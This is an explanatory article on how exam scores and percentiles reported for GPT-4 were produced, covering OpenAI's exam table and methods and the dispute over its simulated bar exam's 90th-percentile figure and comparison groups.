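# Exam Percentiles Reported for GPT-4 and Later AI Models

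## Exam percentiles and the figures OpenAI reported for GPT-4

On March 14, 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model, which is a program that learns from a huge body of text to predict the next word and can then answer questions in writing. OpenAI also published the model's results on exams that people take to enter universities and professions. The best-known result was for the bar exam, which aspiring lawyers in the United States must pass before they can practice. On its launch page, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam with a score "around the top 10% of test takers", while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored "around the bottom 10%". The wording varies slightly within OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The abstract includes "around", the introduction omits it, and the table of results lists GPT-4 at about the 90th percentile and GPT-3.5 at about the 10th.

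Newspapers and legal scholars immediately picked up the 90th-percentile figure. According to *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, a later re-analysis, GPT-4's bar exam performance was perhaps its most publicized ability, but the same score is only at about the 62nd percentile among first-time test takers. The percentiles differ because they compare GPT-4 with different groups of people.

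### Scores, percentiles and reference populations

A raw score is the number or share of exam points someone earns, before any conversion. Raw scores from different editions of an exam are hard to compare because, as ETS's *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms* explains, the questions on one edition can be harder than those on another. (ETS runs the GRE, a graduate admissions test.) Examiners therefore usually convert the raw score to a scaled score, a number on the exam's own reporting scale. On the LSAT, the law school admission test, the raw score is the number of right answers, with no deduction for wrong ones. *LSAT Scoring*, from the Law School Admission Council (LSAC), describes how the council converts that score to a number from 120 to 180.

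A percentile is the percentage of people in a reference population who scored below a given score. For the LSAT, that population is everyone who took the test in the previous three testing years. LSAC recalculates the percentiles every summer, so the percentile for a score of 163 can change from year to year.

A percentile depends on the comparison group, as an invented example shows. Ten first-year and ten final-year geography students take the same 100-point test. The first-years score 41, 48, 52, 55, 58, 60, 63, 66, 71 and 80, and the final-years score 50, 57, 62, 66, 70, 72, 75, 79, 84 and 90. A visitor who scores 68 beats eight of the ten first-years, which is the 80th percentile, but only four of the ten final-years, which is the 40th. If the teacher pools the two classes, the visitor is at the 60th percentile. All three figures are correct, but readers need to know the comparison group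 to interpret them.

The same arithmetic applies to a series of models that keeps improving. The crossing point is the date, or the amount of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), at which models reach a given level of human performance. In the geography test, the median first-year student scores 59 points and the median final-year student scores 71. Models that gained six points a year would pass the second median two years after the first.

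ETS gives two warnings about percentiles, and both apply to GPT-4's results. Percentiles can be compared only when they refer to the same group of people taking the same test, so an 88th percentile on the LSAT and an 89th in SAT Math do not show that a model is about equally good at both. Differences between percentiles also mislead, because the step from 90 to 95 nearly always represents a larger gap in performance than the step from 45 to 55. In most score distributions, people cluster in the middle, so a few extra points there move a candidate past many others.

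The *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) uses the term "user norms" for percentiles based on whoever happened to take a test, such as everyone tested in a certain period or a set of people who chose to take it. The percentiles in OpenAI's table are user norms. They rank GPT-4 among exam takers, not among adults in general or people who do the job the exam leads to.

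### What each exam is for

Three of the exams exist to help admissions offices choose between applicants. People applying to law school take the LSAT, a test of reasoning and reading, which LSAC recommends to schools as a common benchmark when undergraduate grades can vary in meaning. High-school students take the SAT and can use their scores for college admission, scholarships and course placement. Most first take it in the spring of their junior year, according to College Board, which runs the test. College Board's *SAT Participation in the Class of 2025 Surpasses 2 Million Test Takers* (2025) reports that 68% of the test takers in that class took it during the school day instead of on a weekend. The GRE serves the same purpose for applicants to graduate, business or law school, and ETS presents it to faculty as a way to directly compare applicants with different backgrounds. Scores on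 these tests matter because they rank applicants against each other.

GPT-4 took a simulated version of the Uniform Bar Examination (UBE), a two-day exam that most US states use. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) designed it to test the knowledge and skills that every lawyer should have before getting a license. Most jurisdictions are replacing it with the NextGen UBE between July 2026 and July 2028. Candidates can earn up to 400 points. The multiple-choice section, called the Multistate Bar Examination (MBE), counts for 50% of the score, written essays for 30%, and practical drafting tasks for 20%. Each jurisdiction sets its own pass mark. The Bar Examiner's *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)*, also published by the NCBE, lists marks from 260 to 280 for 2020. GPT-4's score of 298 would have been 18 points above the highest of these marks, and GPT-3.5's 213 would have been 47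 points below the lowest.

Rank above the pass mark doesn't affect the license, so in Alaska a candidate who scores 281 gets the same one as a candidate who scores 381. A pass mark is criterion-referenced, meaning it compares a score with a fixed standard, while a percentile is norm-referenced, meaning it compares a score with other people's scores. OpenAI's famous sentence contains both kinds of comparison. GPT-4 scored above the pass mark no matter who else sat the exam, but whether it came around the top 10% depends entirely on the other test takers. The later dispute concerns this second claim.

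The Advanced Placement (AP) exams resemble the bar exam in this respect. High-school students take them after college-level courses and receive a grade from 1 to 5, which serves as a recommendation to colleges about credit. In College Board's *Score Setting and Scoring*, a 5 means extremely well qualified and corresponds to an A or A+ in the college course, a 4 corresponds to an A-, B+ or B, and a 2 means possibly qualified. Because there are only five grades, many students share each one, so a grade corresponds to a range of percentiles, called a score band here.

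### The scores in OpenAI's table

OpenAI published a 34-row table that also includes olympiads, programming contests and a sommelier theory exam. The selection below gives results for the version of GPT-4 that could read images.

| Exam (top of scale) | GPT-4 score | GPT-4 percentile | GPT-3.5 score | GPT-3.5 percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (400) | 298 | ~90th | 213 | ~10th |
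| LSAT (180) | 163 | ~88th | 149 | ~40th |
| SAT Reading & Writing (800) | 710 | ~93rd | 670 | ~87th |
| SAT Math (800) | 700 | ~89th | 590 | ~70th |
| GRE Quantitative (170) | 163 | ~80th | 147 | ~25th |
| GRE Verbal (170) | 169 | ~99th | 154 | ~63rd |
| GRE Writing (6) | 4 | ~54th | 4 | ~54th |
| AP Biology (5) | 5 | 85th–100th | 4 | 62nd–85th |
| AP Macroeconomics (5) | 5 | 84th–100th | 2 | 33rd–48th |
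| AP Calculus BC (5) | 4 | 43rd–59th | 1 | 0th–7th |
| AP English Language (5) | 2 | 14th–44th | 2 | 14th–44th |
| AP English Literature (5) | 2 | 8th–22nd | 2 | 8th–22nd |

No result in the table is clearly typical, including the bar result that made the headlines. The three GRE sections make the cleanest comparison because the same people take all of them. GPT-4 ranked near the very top in Verbal, at about the 80th percentile in Quantitative, and in the middle in Writing, where it did no better than GPT-3.5. The reference population cannot explain this spread, so it must come from the model or from how the graders marked its essays. The English Literature result is even more surprising next to the SAT, where GPT-4 reached the 93rd percentile in reading and writing. Capelouto (2023), in *Here’s how GPT-4 scored on the GRE, LSAT, AP English*, wrote the day after the launch that GPT-4 had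 not done well on tests related to writing.

Further down the table the swings get wider. GPT-4 came in the top 1% on the semifinal of the US biology olympiad and below the 5th percentile on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. On the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for younger high-school students, it got 30 points out of 150, fewer than GPT-3.5's 36. On the AMC 12, the version for older students, it got 60 points, around the middle of the field. (The percentiles for the two AMC contests are rough, because OpenAI had to borrow the previous year's score distributions.)

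One explanation is that the model did well where its training data had plenty of relevant material and badly where a test required reasoning. *Brain in a Vat* (2023), a paper on what large language models lack, makes a similar argument, citing strong results on English-language tests and weak ones on exams such as the Gaokao, China's university entrance exam. This explanation fits the mathematics and programming contests reasonably well, but not AP English Literature, since few subjects have probably produced more writing for a model to learn from.

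Some of the unevenness also comes from differences in who takes each exam. GPT-4 got a 4 in Calculus BC and GPT-3.5 got a 4 in Biology. Both grades carry the same recommendation to colleges, but the calculus grade falls between the 43rd and 59th percentiles, and the biology grade between the 62nd and 85th. These ranges imply that about 41% of the calculus students earned a 5, compared with 15% of the biology students. GPT-4 was therefore very well qualified in calculus by the College Board's standard, but about average among the students who took the exam.

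### Why the table became a measure of speed

When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it said it had trained GPT-3.5 a year earlier as a "test run" of its new training system. In December 2022, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) reported that GPT-3.5 trailed human test takers by about 17% on the multiple-choice half of the bar exam. GPT-4 came out three months later and, by OpenAI's estimate, scored in the top tenth. Illinois Tech, the university of one of the researchers who gave GPT-4 the exam, published an announcement titled *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023). It included a chart of successive GPT models, the last of which scored above the human average.

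Exam percentiles were unusually convenient evidence for people who study how fast AI advances, because they compare models with human candidates. Most tests for language models yield only a percentage of right answers. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, up from 70.0% for GPT-3.5, but those scores don't show which people the newer model overtook. An exam with thousands of human scores seems to allow that comparison. Researchers can mark where weak, middling and strong candidates score, and measure how long models take to move from one level to the next. If that takes decades, schools, employers and regulators can watch it happen and adjust. But if it takes a single generation of models, a system that looks like a poor candidate one year may be competing with good ones the next, so its earlier score would have been a poor guide to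 its progress.

The table implies a different rate of progress for each exam. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the gain was 80 percentile points on the bar, 55 in GRE Quantitative, 48 on the LSAT, 19 in SAT Math, 6 in SAT Reading and Writing and none in GRE Writing. The gain in SAT Reading and Writing was small partly because GPT-3.5 already stood at the 87th percentile. Percentile points also do not represent equal differences in score. In GRE Verbal, GPT-3.5 scored 154, GPT-4 without image input 165, and GPT-4 with it 169. The first 11 score points added 33 percentile points and the last 4 added 3, so a model whose score rose at a steady rate would seem to improve quickly in the middle of the field and slowly near the top.

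The "human range" in such comparisons is also narrower than the phrase suggests. A person at the 10th percentile of bar takers has usually been through law school and knows far more law than almost any member of the public. A model that rises from the 10th to the 90th percentile has overtaken most of these trained candidates. The bar figures cannot show how long models took to get from an ordinary adult's knowledge of law to the bottom of this group.

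The table also dates the crossing point from failing to passing, which falls between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but doesn't show how much more training compute it took. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training compute, citing competition and safety, so readers have to rely on outside estimates for the difference.

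## How GPT-4's answers became exam scores

OpenAI was more open about how it ran the exams, which it described in Appendix A of its technical report. OpenAI and its collaborators chose the questions, wrote the instructions, marked GPT-4's answers or paid someone to mark them, and converted the marks into the scores in the table. No exam board marked the answers. Many of the steps required judgment, and most of these choices probably made little difference, but a few could have moved a score by several points.

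### How OpenAI ran the exams

OpenAI took its questions from the most recent official past exams it could find publicly, or from practice exams in 2022 and 2023 study books it bought. The practice exams are a weaker choice because a commercial publisher's questions may be easier or harder than the official ones, and the percentiles in OpenAI's table mostly describe people who sat the official exam. OpenAI did not train GPT-4 specifically for these exams. It left the bar exam to researchers at Casetext, a legal technology company, and CodeX, a center at Stanford.

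Each multiple-choice prompt (the text a user gives the model) began with worked examples in a similar format. The sample prompt that OpenAI published, for AP Art History, starts with five questions, each with an explanation and the correct letter. One asks about the themes of a work called *No Crying Allowed in the Barbershop*. The answer is sexual stereotyping, and the explanation given is based on the title. GPT-4 then had to answer a sixth question, writing its own explanation before giving a letter. Human candidates get no worked examples during the exam, though many will have studied plenty beforehand.

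A language model picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely word. OpenAI set the temperature to 0.3 for the multiple-choice explanations and 0.6 for the essays, so a second attempt at the same exam could have produced different answers.

Repeatedly adjusting a prompt to raise the score on an exam fits the prompt to that exam and inflates the score. To guard against this, OpenAI obtained two exams for most multiple-choice sections. It adjusted its method on one and ran the other, held-out exam once for the final score, though it reran both AMC mathematics contests after finding a bug that had cut the model's responses short. It had no second exam for the US biology olympiad or a medical self-assessment test, so it used the method it had settled on for AP Biology. After the evaluation,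 OpenAI discovered that its code had collected the models' answer letters in two ways. In most runs, the code read the letter straight from the explanation, but in all the GPT-3.5 runs and some of the GPT-4 runs, it asked for the letter in a separate step. OpenAI believes this had a minimal effect.

When a model takes an exam only once, there is no way to tell how much luck affected its score. This hardly matters on a long exam, but each AMC contest has only 25 questions, worth 6 points each. On the AMC 10, GPT-4 scored 30 points and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 36, so the odd result that the newer model did worse comes from a difference of one right answer. The version of GPT-4 that could not read images also scored 36.

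GPT-3.5 and the text-only version of GPT-4 could not process images. In the multiple-choice sections, OpenAI replaced each picture with a tag and a meaningless file name, so the text-only scores are lower bounds. On AP Statistics, a common wrong response was that nobody could answer without the graph. GPT-4 scored 157 on GRE Quantitative without the pictures and 163 with them. For the free-response questions and the biology olympiad, OpenAI instead described every picture in words, as objectively as it could. It used one set of free-response answers for both versions of GPT-4, which saved a lot of marking. However, reading a diagram is part of what some of these questions test, and OpenAI's staff did that part for the model.

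OpenAI ran each free-response question once and did not adjust the prompt or temperature beforehand, because human marking is slow. One or two contractors with relevant grading experience marked the answers that called for good writing, including those for the GRE and the English, history, government and art history exams. For these answers, OpenAI put a top-scoring sample GRE essay in the prompt to keep GPT-4 from replying too briefly. OpenAI marked the other free-response answers itself, on technical content, using the official rubrics. The GRE Writing score of 4 is based on two essays, marked by at most two people.

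OpenAI needed a separate procedure for Codeforces because the site gives programmers a rating instead of an exam score. It tested the models on ten recent contests of about six problems each and allowed ten attempts per problem. After each contest, it recalculated the model's rating repeatedly, as if the model kept performing the same way, until the rating stopped changing. It simulated every contest 100 times and averaged the results. In about half of the simulations, the model solved no problems and its rating settled at zero, which pulled GPT-4's average down to 392, below the 5th percentile. In their best contests, GPT-4 reached about 1300 and GPT-3.5 about 1000.

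The scores also come from several versions of the model. A version of GPT-4 from March 1, 2023 answered the multiple-choice questions, and an unfinished version from February 23 answered the free-response questions, so an AP grade combines answers from two slightly different models. The biology olympiad result comes from an earlier version, dated December 16, 2022.

### From raw scores to reported scores

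OpenAI then converted the raw scores to each exam's own scale, using what it called the best available approximations of the real methods. For the SAT, it used a conversion chart from an official sample test, found on a test-preparation site. Such a chart is made for a specific test, so the scaled score could be slightly off if OpenAI's held-out exam was a different edition. For the AP exams, it used calculators from a public study site. Their point values came from the official 2019–2020 guidelines, while the free-response questions came from the 2022 exams. OpenAI does not explain how it converted 76 right answers out of 100 on the LSAT to a score of 163.

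The AP calculators combine the two sections of an exam into one grade, and the same raw score can lead to quite different grades. The percentages below are for the version of GPT-4 that could read images.

| AP exam | Multiple choice, right answers | Free response, points earned | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 97% | 85% | 5 |
| Macroeconomics | 77% | 65% | 5 |
| Statistics | 60% | 73% | 5 |
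| Calculus BC | 56% | 50% | 4 |
| English Language | 53% | 53% | 2 |
| English Literature | 73% | 39% | 2 |

GPT-4 earned a little over half the points in both Calculus BC and English Language, but got a 4 in Calculus BC and a 2 in English Language. The table also shows that in English Literature, GPT-4 answered nearly three quarters of the multiple-choice questions correctly, a larger share than in Calculus BC or Statistics, but its three essays lowered its grade. Either GPT-4 read literature much better than it wrote about it, or the contractors marked its essays severely. It is hard to tell which with so few essays and markers.

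For the GRE, OpenAI used a formula:

scaled score = 130 + 40 × share of right answers

GPT-4 answered 33 of the 40 quantitative questions correctly, or 82.5%. Its reported score of 163 is that percentage of 40, plus 130, so each right answer adds one point. The same formula turns 39 right answers in the verbal section into 169.

OpenAI calls this formula official but cites no document from ETS, and there is some reason to doubt the claim. Scaled scores are supposed to correct for differences in difficulty between editions, and a fixed formula can't do that, because 33 right answers earn a 163 whether the questions were easy or hard. It seems safer to treat the GRE scores as approximations. OpenAI lists a 163 in the quantitative section at about the 80th percentile, a 165 at about the 85th and a 161 at about the 75th, so even a two-point error would shift the percentile by about five points.

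### Seen questions and the base model

Some exam questions had appeared in GPT-4's training data, so the model might have recalled an answer instead of working it out. To find these questions, OpenAI removed the spaces and symbols from each one, picked three random strings of 50 characters and searched the training data for them. On the LSAT, the search flagged 39 of the 100 questions. GPT-4 got 25 of those right (64%), against 51 of the other 61 (84%), which suggests that memory didn't help much. The flagged questions may have been harder, though, so this doesn't prove that memory gave no help. Scaled up to a full exam, the unflagged questions alone would have given a 169 instead of a 163. OpenAI reported the 163 because its rule was to publish the lower of the two scores. The search could also miss a reworded question or flag one that GPT-4 had never seen. For example, it flagged all three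 AP English Literature essay tasks, although OpenAI took its AP essay tasks from 2022 and the vast majority of GPT-4's training data ends in September 2021. Perhaps those tasks quote published literature or repeat stock instructions. Still, across all the exams the difference between flagged and unflagged questions was usually small and went in both directions, so contamination does not look like a major source of error in the table.

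OpenAI also tested whether the exam results depended on the last stage of training. It first trained GPT-4 to predict text, which produced the base model, and then trained it further on human feedback about its answers. The base model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice questions, and the finished model averaged 74.0%. OpenAI concludes that GPT-4's performance on exams comes mainly from the first stage. It did not compare the two models on essays, because the finished model's training in following instructions would probably give it an unfair advantage.

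On some exams, the two models' scores differed much more than their averages did. The finished model scored 72% in AP Chemistry against the base model's 58%, a difference of eight questions out of 60, but it scored 77% in AP Microeconomics against the base model's 90%, a difference of four questions out of 30. In GRE Quantitative, OpenAI's formula would give the base model a 153 and the finished model a 157 (both without images). Some of these differences may be a real effect of the later training, and some are presumably luck. The close match between the averages is therefore good evidence about exams in general, though rather weak evidence about any single exam.

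### The simulated bar exam

Daniel Martin Katz, Michael Bommarito, Shang Gao and Pablo Arredondo gave GPT-4 the bar exam and described the experiment in the paper behind the Illinois Tech announcement. They had early access to the model and used a preliminary version. For the MBE, the multiple-choice half, they used official questions that the NCBE had assembled into its first full-length practice exam. For the written half, they used the six essay questions and two drafting tasks from the July 2022 exam, which state bars had put online. No human candidate ever sat this combination of official materials as a single exam. OpenAI searched its training data for the questions and found none.

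These conditions were in one way tougher than those in OpenAI's own exams, because the prompts contained no worked examples. The researchers told GPT-4 to answer as if it were taking the bar exam and to rank its three best choices. One of their two prompts also asked for a justification with legal authority. They ran each prompt three times at each of three temperatures, for a total of 18 attempts at the MBE, which is much more reassuring than a single run.

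On average GPT-4 got 75.7% of the questions right. ChatGPT, the chat version of GPT-3.5, got 49.2%, and Katz and colleagues put the human average at about 68%. GPT-4's scores ranged from 88% in contracts to 61% in civil procedure. It did better than the average human in five of the seven subjects, but worse in constitutional law and torts. In torts it ranked the right answer last of the four choices about 15% of the time.

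A raw MBE score also has to be converted to a scaled score. Eric Martínez's *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance* describes one way to do this, which is to multiply the number of right answers by 190, divide by 200 and look up the result on a chart based on NCBE data. For GPT-4, about 151 right answers become about 144, which corresponds on the chart to a scaled score of roughly 158 out of 200.

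The researchers intervened more in the written half. Each essay question describes a situation and asks three or four subquestions about it, and a human candidate has 30 minutes to answer them all. The researchers noticed that GPT-4 gave more detailed answers when it received one subquestion at a time, so they split the questions up and lightly edited each subquestion into a full sentence. They also split the drafting tasks, which ask the candidate to write a legal document from a file of facts and a small library of law. Splitting these tasks probably helped GPT-4, because part of the difficulty is planning one coherent document from a long file, and the split prompts supplied part of that plan.

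Two of the paper's authors, a tenured law professor and an attorney licensed in several jurisdictions, then marked the answers together on the usual scale of up to 6. They compared GPT-4's answers with good answers from real candidates, debated each mark and tried to err on the strict side. Their essay marks ranged from 3.5 in civil procedure to 5.0 in evidence. GPT-4 had trouble working out who should receive the assets of an invalid trust, gave a wrong answer about a court's jurisdiction, and misapplied the Rule Against Perpetuities, a notoriously difficult property rule. The researchers had expected the drafting tasks to go worse than the essays, because a candidate must rely on the supplied law even where it contradicts real law. But GPT-4 mostly did so, and its marks for the two tasks were 4.2 and 4.1.

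| Part of the exam | GPT-4's raw result | GPT-4's points | ChatGPT's raw result | ChatGPT's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBE (200 points) | 75.7% right | 157 | 49.2% right | 116 |
| Essays (120 points) | 4.2 out of 6 | 84 | 3.0 out of 6 | 60 |
| Drafting tasks (80 points) | 4.2 out of 6 | 56 | 2.8 out of 6 | 37 |
| Total (400 points) | | 297 | | 213 |

This table, from the published paper, gives a total of 297, as does the ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*. OpenAI's table gives 298. The one-point difference comes from the multiple-choice half, the MBE. An article on the legal news site JD Supra gives GPT-4 158 on the MBE and 298 in total. Martínez uses the same MBE score with 140 for the written half, which matches the sum of the 84 and 56 in the published table. The difference is most likely due to rounding.

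The researchers seem to have calculated the 140 by simple proportion, since a mark of 4.2 is 70% of 6, and 84 and 56 are 70% of 120 and 80. Bar examiners instead scale the written half to the MBE, as Martínez explains, so that the two halves have about the same average and spread. The number of points a 4.2 earns therefore depends on how well the other candidates wrote. Proportional conversion works well near the pass mark, since most jurisdictions treat a 4 as passing, and a 4 becomes 133 points, half of New York's pass mark of 266. It's less clear that the proportion would hold further from the pass mark.

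### Repeating the multiple-choice half

Martínez bought the same MBE questions and repeated the experiment. He used the original two prompts but tried five temperatures instead of three, and ran each combination five times. GPT-4 got 75.6% of the questions right over the 50 trials, compared with 75.7% in the original experiment. Neither the temperature nor the choice of prompt made a significant difference, and the averages for the ten combinations all fell between 75.0% and 76.6%. The MBE part of the bar score is about as reliable as any number in OpenAI's table.

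But the two original prompts were similar, so Martínez also compared two that differed more. The bare prompt only asked GPT-4 to answer the following question. The elaborate prompt used the best settings from his replication and added several sample questions with answers and explanations, much as OpenAI had done for its other exams. He ran each prompt five times. GPT-4 got 70.9% right with the bare prompt and 79.5% with the elaborate one, which correspond to scaled scores of about 150 and 164.

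Fourteen points is a large difference for a change of instructions, and it's not obvious which score is fairer. A person who asks GPT-4 a legal question will probably write something closer to the bare prompt, but bar candidates have done months of practice questions, and a few examples in the prompt seem a modest equivalent. The elaborate prompt is the better match for comparisons within OpenAI's table. If the researchers had prompted GPT-4 on the MBE as OpenAI did on the LSAT or the GRE, its total would probably have been nearer to 304 than to 298, so the famous score may be slightly too low in this respect.

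### The dispute over the essay marks

Martínez argues that the original marking of the essays departed so far from the official procedure that nobody can know what score real bar examiners would have given. He did not have the essays marked again.

Official graders receive detailed guidelines for every question, which set out the issues a candidate should raise and the analysis the drafters had in mind. Katz and colleagues report no such rubric. They relied on the representative good answers that Maryland's bar examiners published from the July 2022 exam. These come from candidates who passed, but the Maryland board describes them as neither average passing answers nor necessarily perfect ones, and it doesn't give their marks. This seems to be Martínez's best point. A marker who decides that GPT-4's essay is about as good as a sample still doesn't know which mark to give it, because the sample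 could have been a 4 or a 6.

The two authors who marked GPT-4's answers were experts in law, but they don't report any training as bar graders. Before official graders start, they mark a common set of 30 essays of varying quality without knowing who wrote them. They first rank the essays and then assign marks, until different graders give the same mark to essays of similar quality. The two authors also knew which answers GPT-4 had written. Even careful markers may be more generous or harsher when they know an answer comes from the new model they are writing a paper about.

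Katz and colleagues had already acknowledged that they couldn't replicate the official process and that any such marking varies. They had other lawyers mark samples of the answers, and those marks were as high as their own or higher. Martínez notes that these samples were blinded, but that the outside lawyers apparently had no rubric or calibration either. Katz and colleagues also put all of GPT-4's answers and their marks online and invited readers to judge them. Their main defense is that the marks are unlikely to be "incorrect enough to alter the ultimate conclusions", meaning that GPT-4 passed.

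The researchers are very probably right on that narrower claim, and Martínez largely agrees. When GPT-4 came out, the highest pass mark in any jurisdiction using the exam was Arizona's 273. With 158 points from the MBE, GPT-4 needed 115 from the written half to reach it, which is an average mark of 3.45 by the researchers' own conversion. For GPT-4 to have fallen short, the markers would have had to overrate it by about three quarters of a mark on average across the eight questions. Even with the 150 MBE points it scored using the bare prompt, they would have had to overrate it by about half a mark. Errors of that size are possible, but nearly all of them would have to favor GPT-4, and the outside lawyers saw no sign of them.

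Katz and colleagues write that GPT-4 would likely pass in some or all jurisdictions even with much lower marks on the written half. But if it had written only as well as ChatGPT, it would have earned 97 points for that half and 255 in total, and failed everywhere, since the lowest pass mark was 260.

Determining an exact percentile requires far more precise marking than determining a pass. Martínez works out what would happen if GPT-4's true score on the written half were 131 instead of 140. On the researchers' scale, this 9-point difference is about a quarter of a mark per answer, and two reasonable graders could easily differ by that much on a single essay. GPT-4 would still pass in every jurisdiction, but its estimated rank among first-time takers on the written half would fall from about the 42nd percentile to the 24th, because many candidates have scores close to its own. The choice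 of prompt has a similar effect on the multiple-choice half, where the scores of 150 and 164 correspond to the 64th and 87th percentiles of the same group.

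## Which bar exam takers GPT-4 was compared with

GPT-4's bar exam percentile depends on which candidates it is compared with, even if real bar examiners would have given it exactly 298 points. A score of 298 beats about 90% of the candidates in one group and about 45% in another. OpenAI published the 90% figure without saying which group it described.

### Where the 90th percentile came from

The NCBE releases no official percentiles for the Uniform Bar Exam (UBE). Martínez explains in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance* that states almost always publish only pass rates, because a license depends only on passing. OpenAI described how it calculated its percentiles for exams such as the SAT and the GRE. It said the rest came from official score distributions and listed its sources, but Martínez found nothing about the UBE in them.

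The figure probably came from the researchers who gave GPT-4 the exam. In a footnote to their March 2023 draft, which Martínez quotes, they wrote that on a chart from a recent exam GPT-4's score would be "approaching the 90th percentile of test-takers" and ChatGPT's would be below the 10th. They described the chart only as generally available online. According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), their benchmark was the February 2019 Illinois bar exam.

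Until July 2019, Illinois ran its own exam, which was similar to the UBE, and published percentile charts for it. Candidates in other states used these charts because they had nothing better. *UBE Percentiles*, a page from the bar tutoring company JD Advising, recommends one as the closest available gauge. The percentile for a given score differs widely between July and February, although the page says the numbers don't change drastically between administrations. That may be true from one July to the next. A tutor's blog post, *February 2019 MBE Percentiles* (2019), reports that in Illinois a score of 140 on the multiple-choice half, the MBE, was at the 49th percentile in July 2018 and the 73rd in February 2019. *MBE Percentiles (July 2017)* (2017) shows a similar gap, with the 47th percentile in July 2017 and the 69th in February 2017.

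On the February 2019 chart, a total of 290 is at the 85th percentile and 300 is at the 90th, so 298 is at about the 89th. "Approaching the 90th" was therefore a fair reading of the chart, though the researchers arguably should have specified that the "test-takers" took the exam in February.

GPT-3.5's 10th percentile is harder to explain. Martínez puts its 213 points at about the 2nd percentile on the February chart, but its MBE score alone at about the 10th. OpenAI may have turned "below the 10th" into "around the 10th", or it may have used the MBE figure for the whole exam. Bucerius Law School, where Katz also works, seems to have used an MBE figure in the same way. The school announced that GPT-4 was in the top 15% of human test takers, with a score of 75% against a human average of 68%. Those two percentages are MBE figures, so the rank probably is too. Martínez estimates that GPT-4 was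 at the 86th percentile of July takers on the MBE.

### One score in four groups

Most new law graduates take the bar exam in July, and many who fail try again in February, so most February test takers are repeaters. The table gives Martínez's estimates of GPT-4's percentile in four groups. The two Illinois rows come from the state's charts, and he calculated the other two.

| Reference population | Whole exam (298) | MBE (158) | Written half (140) |
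|---|---|---|---|
| February takers, Illinois | ~90th | ~95th | ~69th |
| July takers, Illinois | ~68th | ~86th | ~48th |
| First-time takers | ~62nd | ~79th | ~42nd |
| Passers | ~45th | ~69th | ~15th |

GPT-4's percentile is about 22 points lower on the July chart than on the February chart. Leaving out the July repeaters lowers it by 6 more points, and leaving out everyone who failed lowers it by another 17.

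GPT-4 did well on the multiple-choice half of the exam (the MBE) against every group, but its written half was above the median only among February takers. This helps explain a result that looked odd in OpenAI's table. The 90th percentile on an exam that is half writing was hard to reconcile with GPT-4's much lower ranks on other writing tests. Those ranks are much more consistent with a model that wrote about as well as an average bar candidate and raised its overall score through multiple choice.

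In the re-analysis, GPT-4's total score was at about the 62nd percentile of first-time takers and near the median of those who passed. Some summaries mistakenly apply the near-median figure to first-time takers. The confusion is understandable, because the abstract gives the 48th percentile both for the written half among July takers and for the whole exam among passers.

### How Martínez estimated the percentiles

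Illinois published no chart for first-time takers, so Martínez had to estimate their scores from other data, starting with the mean. According to the NCBE, first-time takers average 143.8 on the MBE. Because examiners scale the written half to the MBE, he used 143.8 for that half as well, which gives a mean total of 287.6. GPT-4's score of 298 is 10.4 points higher.

How many candidates a lead of 10.4 points overtakes depends on how widely the scores are spread. The usual measure is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a score from the mean. Martínez assumed that the scores follow a normal curve, the symmetrical bell shape in which about two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the mean. The NCBE does not publish a standard deviation for UBE totals, but a pass rate reveals one indirectly:

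standard deviation = (pass mark − mean) ÷ z

Here z is how far the pass mark is above the mean, in standard deviations. It is calculated from the share of candidates who fail. If half fail, the pass mark is at the mean and z is 0. If fewer fail, the pass mark is below the mean and z is negative.

Martínez took the pass rate from New York, which has more candidates than any other jurisdiction and a pass mark of 266. His 62nd percentile implies a standard deviation of about 34, which corresponds to a failure rate of about 26% and a z of about −0.64:

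(266 − 287.6) ÷ −0.64 ≈ 34

GPT-4's lead of 10.4 points is then 0.31 standard deviations, and 62% of a normal curve lies below that point.

For the two halves of the exam, he could use NCBE data more directly, because the NCBE publishes how many July candidates score in each five-point interval on the MBE. GPT-4 scored 158 on the MBE, 14.2 points above the first-timers' mean, and 140 on the written half, 3.8 points below the mean. These differences correspond to the 79th percentile on the MBE and the 42nd on the written half.

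To compare GPT-4 with passers, Martínez cut off the curve at 270, the most common pass mark, and kept only the first-timers above it. By his figures, 31% of first-timers score below 270. GPT-4 beats 62% of all first-timers, but half of those it beats have failed, so among the passers its percentile is

(62 − 31) ÷ (100 − 31) = 45%

The results section of his paper also gives the 45th percentile, but the abstract gives the 48th. The 48 probably comes from a table in the paper that lists percentiles at ten-point intervals. Among people who passed, a score of 300 is at the 48th percentile and 290 is at the 31st, so interpolating puts a score of 298 at about the 45th. The 45th is therefore the better figure to use.

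### What happens when first-timers and repeaters mix

The percentiles for different groups are connected by a simple rule. The percentile of a score in a mixed group is the weighted average of its percentiles in the parts:

mixed percentile = share of first-timers × percentile among first-timers + share of repeaters × percentile among repeaters

The number of people in the whole group who scored below 298 is the number of first-timers who did plus the number of repeaters who did. In the invented geography test, the pooled percentile of 60 was halfway between 80 and 40 because the two classes were the same size.

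Applying the rule to the bar exam requires a percentile among repeaters. Repeaters score an average of 16 points lower than first-timers on the MBE, according to the NCBE data that Martínez cites. If they also score 16 points lower on the written half, their mean total is 32 points lower, at 255.6. If their standard deviation is also 34, GPT-4's score of 298 is 1.25 standard deviations above their mean, which is the 89th percentile.

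About 23% of July takers are repeaters, so the July percentile should be

0.77 × 62 + 0.23 × 89 ≈ 68

That is the same as the figure from the Illinois July chart. The agreement is partly luck, since the chart covers one state in 2018, but it suggests that the estimate for first-timers is about right. For a February exam with 71% repeaters, the national share in 2026, the rule gives

0.29 × 62 + 0.71 × 89 ≈ 81

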